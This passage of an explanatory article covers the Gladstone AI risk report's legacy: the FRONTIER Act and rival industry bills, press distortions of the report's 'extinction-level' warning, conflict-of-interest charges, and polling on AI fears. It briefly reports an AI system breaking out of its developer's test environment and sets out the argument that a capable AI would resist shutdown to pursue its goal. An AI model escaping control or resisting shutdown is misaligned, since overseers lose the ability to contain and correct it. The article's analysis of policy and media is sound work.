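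The bill in Congress closest to Gladstone's fourth line of effort is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which Gladstone's example would have banned training. Developers would not need a licence, but large ones would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and pay for yearly audits. The very largest would also be assessed by independent organisations licensed by the government. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is close to the emergency power that Gladstone wanted.

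The bill defines catastrophic risk far more broadly than the extinction headlines suggest. Its definition includes a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The bill's compute threshold works differently from Gladstone's. Officials must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when they review it, but they may only raise it. This keeps smaller companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, but it doesn't address the problem in the breakout calculation, where a dangerous model needs less compute each year and eventually falls below the threshold.

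Allen's "exogenous shock" may already have happened. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the co-sponsor Erin Houchin notes that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The sponsors had already published a first draft of the bill in June, so the incident did not prompt it, and they did not add a ban on training in response. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

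AI companies have offered their own versions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would turn recent state laws into a national standard, override the states, and strengthen the federal testing centre. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked in October 2026. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, but Hashim credits it with better provisions on security and containment failures. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws.

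Allen has been right so far. The United States has not banned training above any level of compute, and none of these proposals would do so. The industry has probably gone far past Gladstone's example threshold. Developers seldom publish their training compute, but if, after GPT-4's release in March 2023, it kept growing at the fourfold annual rate given in Gladstone's 2023 survey, the largest training runs would have passed 10²⁷ operations by early 2026. A regulator who adopted the example threshold today would have to outlaw every leading lab's products.

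The international proposals have made even less progress. In mid-2026 leading scientists were still calling for a new international body to contain AI risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

### Gladstone's later work

Mark Beall's political committee, Americans for AI Safety, aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024 but failed. The Harris brothers kept briefing officials, and in 2025 Gladstone published a report on a possible US project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a year, the debate had moved from whether the government should stop companies training larger models to whether it should help build them.

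Edouard Harris wrote in 2025 that attitudes inside the government had changed too. He said the team had met strong resistance behind the scenes to using words like "extinction" and even "AGI" in the 2024 report, but whole offices now took AGI seriously. He thought the biggest turning point was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, three months after Gladstone's report. He did not credit the report with changing officials' minds.

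## How did the press present the report, and was the coverage fair?

Journalists put the word "extinction" in their headlines, though officials may have balked at it. Time broke the story on 11 March 2024 and CNN followed the next day, and both articles were mostly accurate. Many of the shorter articles that came after were less careful. Some attributed the warning to the State Department itself, stated a possibility as fact, or presented the report's examples as demands.

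Time obtained the report before its release and warned in its headline of an "'extinction-level' threat from AI", citing a "government-commissioned report". The article's first sentence added the qualifier "could, in the worst case", and Time later named Gladstone, gave the price of the contract and quoted the disclaimer from the report's first page. But the same web page also carries a shorter title without that qualifier, "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk, State-Funded Report Says".

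### Whose warning was it?

"Government-commissioned" is true, and Egan's CNN headline was slightly more exact, with "State Dept.-commissioned". Neither headline named Gladstone as the report's author, though both articles did. The omission matters because a warning carries more weight coming from the State Department than from a four-person firm. *State Department-Commissioned Report Warns AI Could Be an 'Extinction-Level' Threat*, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, never mentions Gladstone.

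Other outlets got the source wrong. The headline of *State Dept* (2024), on the website of the Miami radio station WIOD, puts the department's name and a colon before "AI Poses 'Extinction-Level' Threat", as if the department were speaking. The item first says, correctly, that the department commissioned the report, but three paragraphs later it says the department compiled it. *AI Poses "Extinction Level" Threat, Needs Dedicated Agency* (2024), in the trade publication CDO Magazine, called it a "US Govt Authorized Report", which suggests official approval. *Extinction Level Threat From AI Confirmed By Government Report*, on the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, was the least accurate, because the government had not written the report and its authors had not confirmed anything.

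Gladstone, like the journalists, emphasised the State Department's role. Its announcement, as reproduced by beSpacific, began with the department commissioning "the first-ever assessment" of its kind. The small firm had good reason to mention its famous client, and since few readers would recognise Gladstone's name, editors had good reason to prefer the department's.

The State Department did not answer several requests for comment from Time. A day later, an official told Egan that the department had commissioned the report because it constantly assesses how AI fits its goal of protecting US interests, and stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson also replied to CNN, praising President Biden's executive order on AI and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the remarks that CNN printed, Patterson neither endorsed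 nor disputed the extinction warning.

Writers who relied on Time's article could therefore read the disclaimer from the first day. Common Dreams, WIOD and Fox Business (in *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*) left it out.

### From "could" to "will"

Journalists kept the word "could" more often than the phrase "in the worst case". Common Dreams dropped the phrase, which is a smaller fault than it seems, because journalists had added it themselves. Egan kept both, but wrote that the report "flatly states" the danger, which is an odd way to describe a possibility. Nation News, a newspaper in Barbados, reprinted the story under the headline *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*, which kept "could" but did not say who was giving the warning.

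Nextgov, a news site for people who work in government technology, named Gladstone and was careful to cite the company for the claim that the State Department had commissioned the report. But it also wrote that AI "poses a clear danger" of triggering an extinction-level threat. "Clear" was too strong, because Gladstone had conceded that nobody had direct evidence of how a future AGI would behave. The interview that followed was better. Joel Meyer explained that people feared future systems more than present ones, and the interviewer concluded that "we are safe for now".

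Some outlets added a condition. CDO Magazine wrote of a potential threat "if swift action is not taken", and the technology site TweakTown wrote that such a threat was possible if the government did not adopt the proposed measures. Jeremie Harris had also warned GZERO Media of what the risks could lead to "if they're not properly managed". But proper management could mean many things besides Gladstone's plan. A TweakTown reader could conclude that the choice was between Gladstone's rules and a risk of extinction, when other rules might work or these might fail. Gladstone wrote that some of its recommendations "may be flawed" and that experts should vet them. Neither Time nor CNN reported this, although Egan did mention Gladstone's concern that regulation could "prove harmful" if AI developed more slowly than expected.

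Fox Business avoided the phrase "extinction-level threat" and hedged twice, writing that AI "could potentially lead to human extinction through weaponization and loss of control". This wording gives weaponization a larger role than it has in Gladstone's argument, where loss of control is the route to extinction. The headline about systems "turning on humans" had a basis in the report, which says, in a passage that Time quoted, that advanced systems "may be uncontrollable" if developers build them with current techniques, and "could behave adversarially to human beings by default". The headline left out the "may", the "could" and the condition about current techniques.

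The warning changed most on social media. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes open-source AI tools, complained on X that Time had predicted open models "will cause" an extinction-level event, and called this a "very silly claim". Time had written that AI in general "could" pose an extinction-level threat, and neither Time nor Gladstone had made the prediction Falcon dismissed. VentureBeat then printed the post among the reactions to the report without correcting it.

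Breaking News English made a softer version of the same change in *AI an 'extinction-level threat' says study by experts*, a lesson for English learners. The lesson opens by stating that AI "is an existential threat" and attributes this to "a U.S. report", though the next sentence adds the qualification "worst-case-scenario".

### Examples and options told as demands

Time first gave the threshold for the training ban, just above GPT-4 and Gemini, only "as an example". Later in the same article, it treated the example as the proposal itself, referring to "proposed rules against training AI systems larger than GPT-4". Harris and colleagues had called the whole scheme an "example regulatory regime" and expected regulators "to set their own thresholds".

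The shorter articles mostly left out the numbers, which avoided that mistake but made the rule hard to understand. Giant Freakin Robot wrote of a ban on "excessive computing power". TweakTown described a limit on how much computing power a developer may have "at one time", but Gladstone's thresholds apply to a whole training run, however long it takes.

Time wrote that the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of model weights, with violations "possibly punishable by jail time". Fox Business kept "consider" in its text, but its photo caption said that the report "recommends" outlawing open-source licensing. TweakTown also presented the ban as a firm recommendation. The authors share the blame, because Edouard Harris told Time that it was "an extremely challenging recommendation to make", and journalists can hardly be faulted for using an author's own word.

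The Daily Beast made a similar change to the jail terms. Its article *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, from the same week, has "potential jail time for unauthorized AI development" in the text but only "jail time" in the line under the headline. The shorter wording overstates how settled the idea was, but the plan did call for criminal penalties for the worst violations.

One quotation shows how these errors spread. When Greg Allen told Time that the government was unlikely to adopt "this recommendation", he meant the ban on large training runs. Common Dreams applied his words to the proposal for a new federal agency and said that "experts" thought it unlikely. TweakTown placed them after the proposal to outlaw open-source models. Time's article doesn't show Allen making that prediction about either proposal. The writers had evidently taken the quotation from Time and lost track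 of which recommendation he meant.

VentureBeat's article on the plan itself had a duller headline but informed readers better. It explained both kinds of danger and all five lines of effort without using the phrase "extinction-level threat", and it quoted the authors' warning against placing heavy regulatory burdens on small organisations.

### The charge that the authors had an agenda

The Daily Beast attacked the people behind the report more than its contents. It placed them within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has become increasingly concerned with AI. Edouard Harris denied being an effective altruist. The Daily Beast replied that Harris had spent years on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and had collaborated with MIRI. It concluded that Harris "at least shares many of the movement's views", but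 admitted that it was unclear what the work with MIRI involved. Harris did not respond when it asked.

VentureBeat reported a similar complaint from the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had found Harris on LessWrong calling the paperclip maximizer "a very deep and interesting question". The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI system that pursues a trivial goal so effectively that it destroys everything else. Posting on a forum is weak evidence of belonging to a movement, and so is finding this thought experiment interesting.

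The work with MIRI is more relevant, because Gladstone presented itself as independent. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", that the firm had taken no outside funding, and that it had no ties to organisations with a vested interest in the outcome. Mowshowitz also wrote that effective altruism had not funded Gladstone and had no link to it, though he granted that the report's ideas fit well with those on LessWrong. But he gave no source for the denial, and he shares many of the authors' fears. Readers might reasonably want to know that a lead author had worked with a campaigning group, but that work does not show who paid for the report or whether its arguments are sound.

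The Daily Beast was least fair in describing what people worried about AI believe. It opened with "new age ideologues" who think AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity". Gladstone's argument does not require consciousness, only a very capable system with a goal it could not achieve if it were shut down. Similarly, a chess program protects its king without feeling fear, because it cannot win if it loses the king. People can therefore accept or reject the argument whatever they think about machine consciousness.

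It also wrote that the report had declared AI "an existential threat akin to nuclear weapons". But the sentence most outlets quoted is about the potential of advanced AI to "destabilize global security in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons", which destabilised relations between states but did not cause human extinction.

### Americans for AI Safety

The Daily Beast had better evidence for its other charge, that the report "appears to have doubled as a promotional effort" for Mark Beall's new political committee. Beall and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, launched Americans for AI Safety on the day the report came out. It was a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it spends them independently of candidates. Beall told VentureBeat that it was, as far as he and Steinhauser knew, the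 first super PAC devoted to AI safety. They planned to raise millions of dollars for a national campaign to educate voters.

Jeremie Harris replied that Beall ran the committee entirely independently and that Gladstone had no part in the timing. That may be true, but Beall had co-written the report and could easily have known when it would appear, so the shared date was probably no accident. Beall also linked the two, telling VentureBeat that Gladstone had done "a great service" and that "now, the real work begins". But using a report's publicity is different from writing the report to get it, and the State Department had invited bids about seventeen months before the launch. Nobody hid the connection either, since Time's first article described Beall's departure and the new committee.

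Time also pointed out a more ordinary conflict of interest, which the Daily Beast missed. Gladstone's business was briefing government employees on AI, and the plan recommended that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI. This may well be a good recommendation, but the firm stood to gain from it in a way that it did not from predictions of extinction.

This kind of politics now involves far more money. In June 2026 Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three political committees, said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million.

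### Public opinion and the later headlines

Headlines about extinction returned in September 2026. Veiga reported for the Associated Press, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, that warnings from inside the industry had revived the debate over whether AI could escape human control. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that other researchers backed a former Anthropic researcher's warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Readers could hardly mistake that warning for the government's view, as they could with the Gladstone report in 2024.

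In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, Klippenstein (2026) complained of "sensational headlines" and argued that US intelligence agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. Klippenstein also claimed that warnings of an AI apocalypse "dominate Americans' collective imagination", which polls only partly support.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38 per cent of them "very" and 35 per cent "somewhat". Like Gladstone's phrase, the question was about a possibility, and people can worry about an outcome they think improbable. The share is much lower when pollsters ask whether extinction is likely. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May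 and June 2026. In it, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The polls covered different groups at different times, and Quinnipiac's followed the new warnings, but the wording probably explains much of the gap.

Americans also worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, a danger Gladstone compared to weapons of mass destruction, than about autonomous AI agents, which it connected with extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent said the first concerned them more, and 33 per cent said the second.

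None of these polls covered the Gladstone report, and the timing gives little reason to think it changed many minds. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, before the report came out. It was 51 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2026. Time's March 2024 article cited a poll in which more than 80 per cent of Americans already believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

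Fear of extinction in particular has since grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Fox Business and Common Dreams, which have very different audiences, had both carried the warning in 2024.
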